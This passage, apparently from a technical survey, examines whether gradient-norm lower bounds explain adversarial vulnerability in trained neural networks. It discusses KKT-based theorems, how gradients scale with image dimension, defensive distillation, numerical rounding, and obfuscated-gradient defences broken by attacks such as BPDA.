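where p is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. Some network classifies all of these inputs correctly and keeps the boundary at a distance of order √d from each of them. But if each label makes up at least a fraction c of the examples, every KKT point has a single perturbation of length O(√(d/(c²n))) that flips all the positive examples, and its reverse flips all the negative ones. For orthogonal inputs with n proportional to d, the length of this perturbation doesn't grow with the dimension. With d = 784, the condition allows 261 orthogonal inputs but only about five random ones.

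Their introductory example has one input x_j = √d e_j along each axis, with half of the inputs labelled positive. A robust network assigns one unit to each example, with weight vector 2x_j/d, bias −1 and output weight equal to the label y_j. Each input activates only its own unit and is √d/2 away from activating any other. Halving the weight vectors and removing the biases leaves the outputs at the examples unchanged and makes the weights smaller, which the minimization favours. At each example, all the other units are now exactly at their activation threshold. From a positive example, a step of length 2√2 activates all the units with negative output weights and changes the output from 1 to −1.

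In this example the gradient norm is misleading. For the non-robust network, software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 would compute a gradient norm of 1/√d at each example, which is 0.036 for d = 784. The robust network's gradient norm is twice as large. The non-robust network's margin ratio is 28, but its boundary is only 1.41 away. Its strong slope, which measures the fastest descent at a kink, is 0.71 and gives the right distance. For this network, a lower bound of, say, 0.05 on the computed gradient norm fails at every training example, even though the network is vulnerable.

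The proof of the general theorem also does not use the gradient. It uses the KKT formula to show that every example has a margin of exactly 1. Moving a positive example along the perturbation then never increases the contribution of units with positive output weights, while the contribution of the others falls by at least 2. A gradient bound still follows, because if the output falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of ‖z‖, the gradient norm must reach at least 2/‖z‖ somewhere on the way, though not necessarily at the example itself.

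The theorem covers only training examples. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random training inputs, far more than the theorem allows, at least 92% of them had margins within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all of these, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect. To get close to a KKT point, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰ and kept increasing the learning rate.

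*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs. The data form K clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d and Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ in each coordinate. With at least K log²d training examples, every KKT point classifies new inputs accurately with high probability. However, adding or subtracting a single perturbation of length O(√(d/(c²K))) flips the classification of nearly all of them, where c is now the smaller label's share of the clusters. Another network exists that is just as accurate and is robust to perturbations of length √d/8. The theorem requires the clusters to be very well separated. For d = 784, even two clusters with orthogonal centres meet this condition only if τ is below about 0.05, which puts typical inputs within about 1.4 of centres that are 40 apart.

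Frei and colleagues use gradients only to build intuition. Near a typical input, their robust network responds to one cluster direction and has a gradient norm of order 1/√d. A linear classifier that adds up all K directions has a gradient norm of order √(K/d), so its decision boundary is closer to the input. The formal proof uses the KKT conditions to show that trained ReLU networks are also sensitive to all K directions. The robust network shows that high accuracy alone cannot imply a useful lower bound on the gradient norm, so any proof of such a bound must use some property of training.

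Haldar and colleagues embed d-dimensional clusters in a D-dimensional space and shift each cluster by a random vector. The data then no longer lie in one subspace, so training puts weight on the D − d extra directions. At convergence, perturbations confined to these directions flip the label, and their ℓ∞ size shrinks as D − d grows. The proof again uses the KKT formula, not a gradient bound. The paper describes the limit in which D − d tends to infinity, but when d and the number of clusters are fixed, its assumptions rule out this limit because they keep D below order d²/log d.

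Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover. Adding a grey border to MNIST images made convolutional networks easier to attack, although the border carries no information. Raising the resolution of ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches from 64 to 320 pixels a side also made networks more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, while the estimated intrinsic dimension of the data stayed almost constant.

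### Deeper networks and other optimizers

The argument about unused directions partly extends to any depth. If the first layer is fully connected and the data lie in a subspace, training does not change the off-subspace components of its weights, and nothing else in the network depends on them. Let b be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs of the first-layer units. At an input x in the subspace, the off-subspace component of the gradient has norm about ‖b‖√(u/d). For two-layer ReLU networks, ‖b‖² is k/m. In a deeper network, ‖b‖ depends on all the trained layers above, so a proof still has to show that it stays large.

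The KKT proofs are harder to extend to deeper networks. In a two-layer network, the sign of a unit's output weight determines whether the unit raises or lowers the output. In a deeper network, a first-layer unit can raise the output at one input and lower it at another, so the step that compares positive and negative units doesn't work without changes.

Recent work has extended the convergence theorem behind these proofs. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that some non-homogeneous deep networks also come to satisfy the KKT conditions approximately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers Adam and Muon, which practitioners use. Its margin problem allows non-Euclidean norms, under which the w_j need not be the combinations of training inputs from which the robustness proofs start. *On the Rate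 of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies convergence from the perspective of adversarial robustness and states the KKT theorem for two-layer ReLU networks. Convergence to a KKT point does not by itself make a deep network vulnerable, so proving vulnerability would need a further argument.

| Assumption | Theorems that need it | Practical networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | All the robustness theorems in this section | Usually have many more |
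| Training changes only the first layer | Wang and colleagues; Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi; Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir | Usually train every layer |
| Weights stay within C₀/√m of their starting point | Wang and colleagues | Generally move further |
| Data lie exactly in a subspace | Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi; Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir | Approximately true of MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Standard initial scale and no weight penalty | Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, for a large off-subspace gradient | Often use a weight penalty |
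| Smooth activation with slope at least s | Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir | True of smoothed leaky ReLU, false for ReLU |
| Nearly orthogonal examples or cluster centres | Vardi and colleagues; Frei and colleagues; Haldar and colleagues | Unlikely for raw images, whose non-negative pixels give large inner products |
| Convergence to a KKT point | Vardi and colleagues; Frei and colleagues; Haldar and colleagues | Stop after finitely many steps, usually far from the limit |

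## Measurements of gradient norms in trained networks

Practical networks rarely meet the assumptions of the proofs for trained networks, so the evidence for a gradient-norm lower bound has to come from measurements. Most researchers have measured the loss gradient at individual data points, but the vulnerability theorems require the margin gradient to stay large from the data point to the decision boundary.

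### What a test has to measure

For an input x with margin f(x) > 0, let β(r) be the smallest norm of the margin gradient at any point within distance r of x where f is positive. By the distance theorem, the decision boundary lies within r of x if

r × β(r) ≥ f(x).

A researcher could check this inequality at every test image, with r set to the attacker's budget, and report the share of images that satisfy it. This share doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

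An average gradient norm is much weaker evidence. An average of 1 is compatible with a norm of 10 at a tenth of the inputs and zero at all the others. In general, if the average is μ and no norm exceeds M, the share of inputs with a norm of at least β is only guaranteed to be

(μ − β) / (M − β),

which is 5% for μ = 1, M = 10 and β = 0.5. The probabilistic bound concerns the low percentiles instead. The 5th percentile of the norm is the largest β for which that bound holds with γ = 0.05.

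Percentiles of the gradient norm at data points still cover only the centre of each ball. Sampling more points inside the ball helps, but the smallest sampled norm is never below the true minimum, so sampling tends to overestimate β(r).

### Why gradients grow with image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied how the loss gradient depends on the number of input coordinates, d. Their theorem covers ReLU networks at initialization, including convolutional ones. It assumes that the weights of a unit with n inputs have mean zero and variance 2/n, that different weights are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights.

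The proof works by counting paths through the network. The derivative of a score f_k with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths of active units from that pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross-terms between different paths cancel. Each remaining term has a factor of 2/n × 1/2 = 1/n for every unit on its path.

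To add up these products, imagine a walk that starts at the output and repeatedly steps back to a randomly chosen input of the current unit. The product of the factors 1/n is the probability of following a given path. Every walk ends at some pixel, so the products for all pixels and paths add up to 1. (If the output has no ReLU, the total is 2, which doesn't affect the scaling.)

The average squared ℓ₂ norm of ∇f_k is therefore the same for every architecture and image size. If all pixels are connected to the output in the same way, each derivative is typically of size 1/√d, and the ℓ₁ norm grows as √d. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly, and convolutional networks nearly do.

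The ℓ₁ norm determines the first-order effect of an ℓ∞ attack, so the theorem predicts that an attack can change each pixel less when the image is larger. The value of √d is seven times as large for ImageNet photographs at the common size of 224 pixels a side as for CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels a side.

| Pixels a side | d (three colours) | √d | Predicted ℓ₁ norm, relative to 32 pixels | Change per pixel for the same rise in loss |
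|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 111 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 222 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 7 | 1/7 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 443 | 8 | 1/8 |

The theorem gives only an average over random weights, so it isn't a lower bound on the gradient norm. A squared norm that averages 1 could be 100 in one out of a hundred draws of the weights and zero in the rest.

The step from the scores to the loss also depends on the network's confidence. If q_k is the predicted probability of class k and c is the true class, the variance of each loss derivative is that of a score derivative multiplied by

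(1 − q_c)² + Σ q_k², summed over k ≠ c.

This factor is 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely, as is roughly the case at initialization. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.999 and one other class the remaining 0.001, the factor is 0.000002, and the loss gradient is about 670 times smaller than at initialization. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat the factor as constant in the theorem and rely on experiments for trained networks.

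### Image size after training

For these experiments they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying adjacent pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each image size and strength of adversarial training, keeping the number of parameters the same. They averaged the ℓ₁ norm of the loss gradient over test images during the last 20 epochs.

After ordinary training, the average input-gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension, and the networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as the norm grew. Their accuracy did not depend on image size. Weak adversarial training slowed the norm's growth but did not eliminate it.

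Solving the task doesn't require the gradient to grow, because the enlarged images contain no new information. A network could first average each block of copied pixels, which would split the derivative for an original pixel equally among its copies and keep the ℓ₁ norm the same at every size. The measured norm grew, so ordinary training did not produce such a network.

As the training perturbations grew, the dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared. It was nearly gone at a perturbation size of about 0.0005 in the paper's normalized units, where accuracy also began to suffer. That is roughly 0.01% of the pixel range, about 300 times smaller than 8/255, the usual limit for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The finding that the growth with image size persists after adversarial training therefore applies only to very weak adversarial training.

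Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 real high-resolution ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrinking them from 256 pixels a side. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way. This time the extra pixels carried information, and adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better at full resolution than on the shrunken images.

Another experiment from the same paper shows that the gradient norm at initialization can be a poor guide to the norm after training. In theory, a layer that averages blocks of *a* values shrinks the initial gradient norm by a factor of √*a*. Three such layers, each averaging blocks of four, replaced layers that skip positions, which should make the initial norm eight times smaller. The networks with averaging layers were indeed more robust after training, but their gradient norms were about ten times larger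 than at initialization. The networks that skip positions showed no such increase.

### What the averages leave open

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences at many strengths, and attacked them with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average norm of a network's loss gradient predicted almost exactly the share of images whose classification the attack could change, regardless of the defence. This is good evidence that networks with larger average gradients are more vulnerable. But it compares averages across networks, so it doesn't show that a vulnerable network has a large gradient at most images.

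During training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images and rose on the test images. The gap between them grew as √d, where d is the input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may recover their initial gradient properties away from the training data.

Saturation could also produce such a gap. Take a two-class network whose margin gradient has norm 2 at every input. Suppose it classifies 90% of the test images correctly with a margin of 10 and misclassifies the rest with a margin of -10. The loss gradient then has norm 0.00009 at the correctly classified images and almost 2 at the others. Its average norm over the test set is 0.2, more than 2,000 times the median, and nearly all of that average comes from the errors. If the network classifies every training image correctly with a margin of 10, the average over the training set is 0.00009.

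The loss curves are consistent with this explanation. From about epoch 40, test cross-entropy rose while test error kept falling, which happens when a network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. Measuring the margin gradient on both sets of images would help distinguish the two explanations, because saturation does not affect it.

### Predicted and observed fooling rates

Dohmatob and colleagues tested their fooling-rate theorem on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 8 apart. With two classes, f is a single score, so this test involves the margin gradient. They drew random subspaces of several dimensions, ran FGSM inside each one, and compared the share of images whose classification flipped with the theorem's lower bound. The observed rates exceeded the bound in every case, over five runs with different initial weights.

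In a second test, they computed the gradient directions at 1,000 images and took the single direction that accounted for most of their squared length. They then perturbed separate test images along that direction. The share of images whose predicted class changed rose quickly with the perturbation budget and again exceeded the bound.

FGSM may miss some possible flips, so the true fooling rates are at least as high as the observed ones. The theorem's prediction therefore held for this network, but the test doesn't show that the network satisfies the theorem's assumptions. If the formula predicts 60% and the attack flips 80%, the prediction is correct even if the gradient is weak or unstable and the attack succeeded for another reason, such as a steep drop in the margin near the boundary.

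Checking the assumptions requires β, γ and the variation of the gradient around each image. Dohmatob and colleagues plot the fooling rates and the bounds but do not report these three quantities separately. They write that fully trained ReLU networks have a nearly constant gradient around each input, but they give no measurements of it.

### Distributions of the margin ratio

The curves for the LeNet still contain some information about gradients, because the bound counts inputs with a small margin ratio. The margin ratio at x is at most t exactly when

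‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ f(x)/t.

If 60% of inputs have a margin ratio of at most 2, the gradient norm at those inputs is at least half the margin. The distribution of the margin ratio therefore gives a probabilistic lower bound on the gradient norm relative to the margin. Combined with gradient stability, this bound would be enough to prove vulnerability.

Dohmatob and colleagues write that the margin ratio of fully trained networks is typically of order 1, while the length of an image is of order √d. They cite *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018), which used margin ratios to predict the difference between a network's training and test accuracy. That paper computed the margin ratio of each training image, using the true class, at the input and at several hidden layers.

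Their plots show three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, all with training accuracy close to 100% but test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The more accurate networks had larger margin ratios at the hidden layers. At the input layer, which matters for adversarial examples, the most accurate network had slightly smaller ratios than the least accurate one.

These distributions don't show that the margin ratio is of order 1. Jiang and colleagues divided every ratio by the square root of the data's total variance, which removes the absolute scale. If every pixel value has variance 1, that divisor is √3072, or about 55, so a plotted value of 0.02 would mean a distance of 1.1. The plots also can't show how the ratio changes with d, because all CIFAR-10 images have the same number of pixels.

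The plots also leave out misclassified images and cover only training data, on which networks tend to have larger margins. An image with a near-zero gradient would have a very large margin ratio. Jiang and colleagues summarize each distribution mainly by its median, its quartiles and two limits that exclude outliers, so a few such images would hardly affect the summary.

### Loss gradients of individual examples

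Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, recorded the ℓ₂ norm of the loss gradient with respect to each training input after every epoch and averaged it over the training run. They call examples with a low average "easy" and those with a high average "hard". To make networks more robust, they train new ones on only the easy examples.

For ImageNet photographs of peacocks, the averages had a long-tailed distribution. In the plotted examples, the gradient at an easy photograph dropped early and stayed low, while the gradient at a hard one stayed high for much longer. When an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was attacked with PGD at 8/2550, a tenth of the usual limit, its accuracy on the attacked training images fell roughly linearly from the easiest to the hardest.

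The result links small loss gradients to robustness, but saturation of the loss alone would produce such a link. An image with a large margin has a small loss gradient because the loss saturates. If the margin gradient is about the same everywhere, that image is also further from the decision boundary.

Averaging gradient norms over epochs makes it harder to draw conclusions about the finished network. The CIFAR networks trained for 300 epochs. If an example's gradient norm were 1 for the first 30 and 0.001 afterwards, its average would be about 0.1, or about 100 times the final value.

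A lemma that Ramesh and colleagues take from earlier work explains why the loss gradient becomes small at training examples. It has a simple version for a single example and a fully connected first layer with weight matrix W. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs of the first-layer units. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is g xᵀ and the gradient for the input is Wᵀg, so

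‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖∇_W L‖ / ‖x‖.

When the network fits an example so well that the example's weight gradient is almost zero, its input gradient is also almost zero unless W grows to compensate. The inequality does not restrict the margin gradient, which can stay large while g tends to zero.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training shifted the distribution of average norms to the right, leaving fewer examples with low values. However, they normalized the values, so the shift doesn't show that the gradients became larger. For example, suppose they divided each distribution by its largest value. If adversarial training reduces the typical norm from 0.2 to 0.1 and the largest from 10 to 1, the normalized typical value rises from 0.02 to 0.1.

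In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also compare easy and hard examples under adversarial training. They approximate the norm of the training-loss gradient by the length of the error vector p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. They did not measure the input gradient of the loss or of the margin.

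The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the score gradients, weighted by the entries of the error vector. The length of the error vector therefore reflects only the network's confidence, not the margin gradient.

The linear model in their theoretical analysis shows this. Its score is w · x + b with ‖w‖ = 1, so its margin gradient has norm 1 at every input, easy or hard. Their theorem uses the probability of the wrong class multiplied by ‖x‖, which they describe as a gradient norm on the inputs. That product is the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights w, since the input gradient doesn't contain the factor ‖x‖.

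Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network had misclassified them during training, then compared the 10,000 easiest with the 10,000 hardest. They trained networks with adversarial budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8. The error vector stayed short at every budget for easy images but became much longer for hard images as the budget grew. So adversarial training keeps the loss from saturating on hard examples but not on easy ones, which is further evidence against a uniform lower bound on the loss gradient. They leave open whether the margin gradient differs between the two groups.

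### Gradients throughout a ball

The measurements described so far concern the gradient at data points. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir also measured how much the gradient changed along lines starting at test images. Their data limit how far the norm falls along those lines, because if the gradient changes by at most a fraction ρ of its initial norm, the norm stays at least 1 − ρ times its initial value. They sampled only some lines, so the gradient could still be smaller elsewhere in the ball.

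Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, developed an algorithm that computes, for every input coordinate, an interval guaranteed to contain the derivative of the output at every point of the ball. An efficient method for finding the exact extremes in large networks is unlikely to exist, because computing the largest ℓ₁ norm of the gradient is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

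The algorithm first bounds the input of every hidden unit over the ball. If a ReLU's input stays positive, its slope is 1, and if it stays negative, its slope is 0. Otherwise the slope is uncertain and can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose one active unit contributes 0.5 to a pixel's derivative and two uncertain units contribute up to 0.3 and −0.2. The derivative then stays between 0.3 and 0.8 throughout the ball. If the last contribution could reach −0.6 instead, the interval would run from −0.1 to 0.8, so the derivative could be zero.

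In deeper networks, uncertainty accumulates as RecurJac works backwards from the output. To limit this, it merges units with a known slope into the neighbouring weight matrices, which reduces the problem to a shallower network.

Such intervals give a lower bound on the gradient norm. If the output's derivatives with respect to an image's two pixels lie in [0.3, 0.8] and [−0.5, −0.4] throughout the ball, the norm there is at least √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. At a kink, the intervals contain the slopes on both sides and all values between them. For |x| + 1, the interval around zero is [−1, 1], so the method correctly gives no positive bound. The method applies to the margin when the output is the difference between two scores.

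Zhang and colleagues used the intervals to find balls in which the gradient of the output is never zero. The radius of these balls shrank steadily as the networks became deeper. Part of the decrease may come from the method. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) presents RecurJac as a special case of a more general method and describes RecurJac's intervals as relatively loose. In a two-layer ReLU network, for example, every interval contains zero once all the hidden units are uncertain, even if the true gradient is never zero.

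A ball without stationary points is also not enough to prove that the boundary is close. With a margin of 3 and a certified lower bound of 0.5 on the gradient norm, the distance theorem requires a ball of radius 6. None of these studies reports a comparison of r × β(r) with the margin for a large sample of test images, which would test the assumption.

### Transformers and language models

These results may not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image classifiers. Transformers have residual connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover these connections, because the connections don't follow the weight distribution it assumes. Attention layers also combine signals using weights that depend on the input, so path counting with fixed weights doesn't apply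 to them.

Scale needs particular care in a language model. The network represents each input token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called an embedding, and researchers can differentiate the output with respect to these embeddings. If the first operation rescales each embedding to a fixed length, then doubling all the embeddings leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient. A value of β is then meaningful only relative to their length.

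Even with a suitable scale, the distance theorem would show only that the boundary is close in embedding space. An attacker who can change only the text has to replace whole tokens, and the nearest point on the boundary usually does not correspond to any text.

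## When gradients vanish in trained networks

Researchers have found many trained networks whose gradients are close to zero, or exactly zero. Each of them violates some gradient-norm lower bound, but it may still be easy to attack. A small gradient can mean three different things:

- The loss is saturated. The loss gradient is tiny because the network is confident, but the margin gradient is not.
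- The input lies on a plateau. The margin function is flat there and drops steeply nearby.
- The slope is gentle. The margin changes slowly throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

Only a gentle slope makes the input robust. The table gives a one-dimensional example of each, at x = 0.01.

| Situation | Margin function | Margin | Margin gradient | Loss gradient (size) | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
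| Saturated loss | 2000x | 20 | 2,000 | 0.000004 | 0.01 |
| Plateau | tanh(1000x) | 1 | 0.000008 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |
| Gentle slope | Tangent to tanh(1000x) at 0.01 | 1 | 0.000008 | 0.000002 | About 120,000 |

The function tanh(1000x) and its tangent at x have the same margin and gradient there, so the margin ratio is about 120,000 for both. This ratio is the correct distance to the decision boundary for the tangent, but it is about 12 million times too large for tanh(1000x). A researcher has to look at other points to tell the two functions apart.

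The saturated loss and the plateau come from the same classifier. If its score is 2000x, the probability of the predicted class minus that of the other class is tanh(1000x). This plateau comes from differentiating probabilities, so differentiating the scores instead removes it. A plateau that starts inside the network is harder to remove. For example, ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) has slope zero at x = 0.01, and rescaling the output doesn't change that. Finlay and Oberman warn that the loss of a ReLU network can rise rapidly close to an input where its gradient is small.

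Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, show how curvature limits the protection. They approximate the loss around x by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss that flips the label, and ν the largest curvature. As the gradient at x tends to zero, their upper and lower bounds on the distance to the boundary both tend to

√(2c/ν).

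With c = 0.5 and ν = 4, an input with zero gradient is 0.5 away from the boundary. The input is robust only if the curvature is small too.

The quadratic approximation doesn't solve the problem of saturation. For the two-class network with a linear score, a margin of 10 and a margin gradient of norm 2, it estimates the distance to the boundary as 87, while the true distance is 5.

### Defensive distillation

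The best-known case of vanishing gradients is defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed as a way to make networks robust. The method divides the scores by a temperature T before the softmax, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. The defender then runs the second network at T = 1.

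Papernot and colleagues tested distillation against an attack that changes at most 112 input values to reach a chosen wrong class. At T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy hardly changed. They also measured the average size of the derivatives of the output probabilities at 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ at 7,908 images for the distilled network and at 8 for the ordinary one. A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

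*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traces the vanishing gradients to the size of the network's scores. Distillation divides the scores by a temperature of 100 during training, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

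Suppose the ordinary network has a margin of 5 and a margin gradient of norm 1. If distillation multiplies every score by 100, the margin becomes 500 and the gradient norm 100, so the margin ratio is still 5. The loss gradient is the margin gradient times a factor, and that factor falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The loss gradient therefore almost vanishes even though the margin gradient has grown. If anything, the distilled network satisfies a stronger lower bound of the kind that the vulnerability theorems use.

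Carlini and Wagner's attack divides the scores by the distillation temperature T before applying the softmax, with two other small changes. On a distilled network, it reached the chosen class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, though Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled networks.

In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner made distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 predict every class they targeted. The average ℓ₂ length of the perturbations was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 without distillation, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit of distillation marginal. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, so distillation may add a little robustness, but far less than a drop in the gradient by a factor of up to 10³⁰ would suggest.

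FGSM fails on a distilled network because the computed gradient is almost always zero. Dividing the scores by the distillation temperature T restores the gradient, but they observed that FGSM still fails, and this remains unexplained.

### Rounding

Rounding can turn a very small gradient into exactly zero. In single precision, a number has 24 significant binary digits, so 1 + exp(−f) rounds to 1 once exp(−f) is below 2⁻²⁴, which happens when the margin f is above 24 × log 2, or about 17. The computed probability of the true class is then exactly 1. If the software computes the loss gradient by subtracting that probability from 1, the result is zero.

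At a margin of 17, the factor should be about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which single precision can represent easily, but computing it as 1 minus the probability of the correct class rounds it to zero. Software that computes the probability of the wrong class directly keeps a nonzero value until the margin passes about 100.

With more than two classes, rounding can also change the gradient's direction. At a margin of 30, the weight on the true class's score in the cross-entropy gradient may round to zero while the weights on the other classes' scores remain nonzero. The attacker then raises the other classes' scores without trying to lower the true class's score.

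A margin of 500 is too large for either method in single precision. In double precision, exp(−500) is representable, and a direct computation recovers the gradient. The decision boundary doesn't depend on the number format, so if an attack fails with single-precision gradients but succeeds with double-precision ones, the network was not robust in either format.

Quantized networks, which store their weights in very few bits, also have vanishing gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, trace this to the way signals pass through the trained network, and find that it makes such networks look robust when they are not. They rescale the network's scores with a temperature, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged, and their attacks then succeed almost every time. Rescaling cannot make a zero margin gradient nonzero, so most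 of the apparent robustness must have come from saturation.

### Why evaluators use losses based on scores

Saturation also weakens attacks on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack losses on an undistilled MNIST network. Two of these losses subtract the target class's value from the largest value for any other class, with negative results set to zero. One uses probabilities and the other uses scores. In the average case over target classes, the version with scores always found an adversarial example, while the version with probabilities found one between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept pixels within their valid range.

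To explain the difference, they followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, the target class's score changed almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. The class's probability therefore followed a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the start. For one of the losses, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

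This is some of the best evidence that score gradients do not vanish in trained networks where the loss gradient does. It is still weaker than a local lower bound, because the correlation can be high even if the score has short flat stretches, and because the measurement covers the target's score rather than the margin.

Some score-based attacks fail even though their gradients don't vanish. One version of the attack that Papernot and colleagues used adds up the changes in all the scores, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes, which makes the attack fail. The useful quantity is the difference between the leading scores.

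A plain difference between scores still grows when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, therefore divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The resulting loss does not change when all the scores are rescaled or shifted by a constant. In the paper's large evaluation, this loss was the most reliable, in that it never fell as far behind the best attack on a model as its competitors did. The cross-entropy loss is still useful against randomized defences, where the attacker wants to lower the true class's probability as far as possible instead of just crossing the decision boundary.

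AutoAttack was still the benchmark for MALT in 2024, but changing the loss, as AutoAttack does, removes only saturation at the output, not plateaus inside the network. AutoAttack's creators also caution that their loss can perform poorly on discontinuous classifiers.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that a defence's design makes useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

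| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest) | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The list doesn't change until the pixel value crosses a threshold, so the network's gradient with respect to its input is zero almost everywhere.

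To get past such plateaus, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the step that causes the plateaus with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns nearly the same image it was given, as JPEG compression does, the approximation can be the identity function. The resulting gradient approximates the overall slope across many plateaus, even though the true gradient on each one is zero.

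The count of seven out of nine includes defences with gradient problems other than small norms. Random resizing makes the gradient noisy, and another randomized defence made the gradient explode by dividing by numbers close to zero. A lower bound on the gradient norm may well hold in such cases even though gradient attacks fail.

The plateaus in thermometer encoding also come from a step the defenders added, not from training. But training alone can also produce misleading gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites an earlier result that adversarial training with one-step attacks has a degenerate solution, in which a linear approximation of the loss is unreliable. The paper treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and calls for a metric that would measure it without a custom attack for each network.

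Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of a misleading gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the success rate, or an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%.

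Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed one of these signs in its original evaluation. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended network reduced it only to 80%.

Adversarial training by itself, as Mądry and colleagues proposed it, did not show obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the robustness claims made for it.

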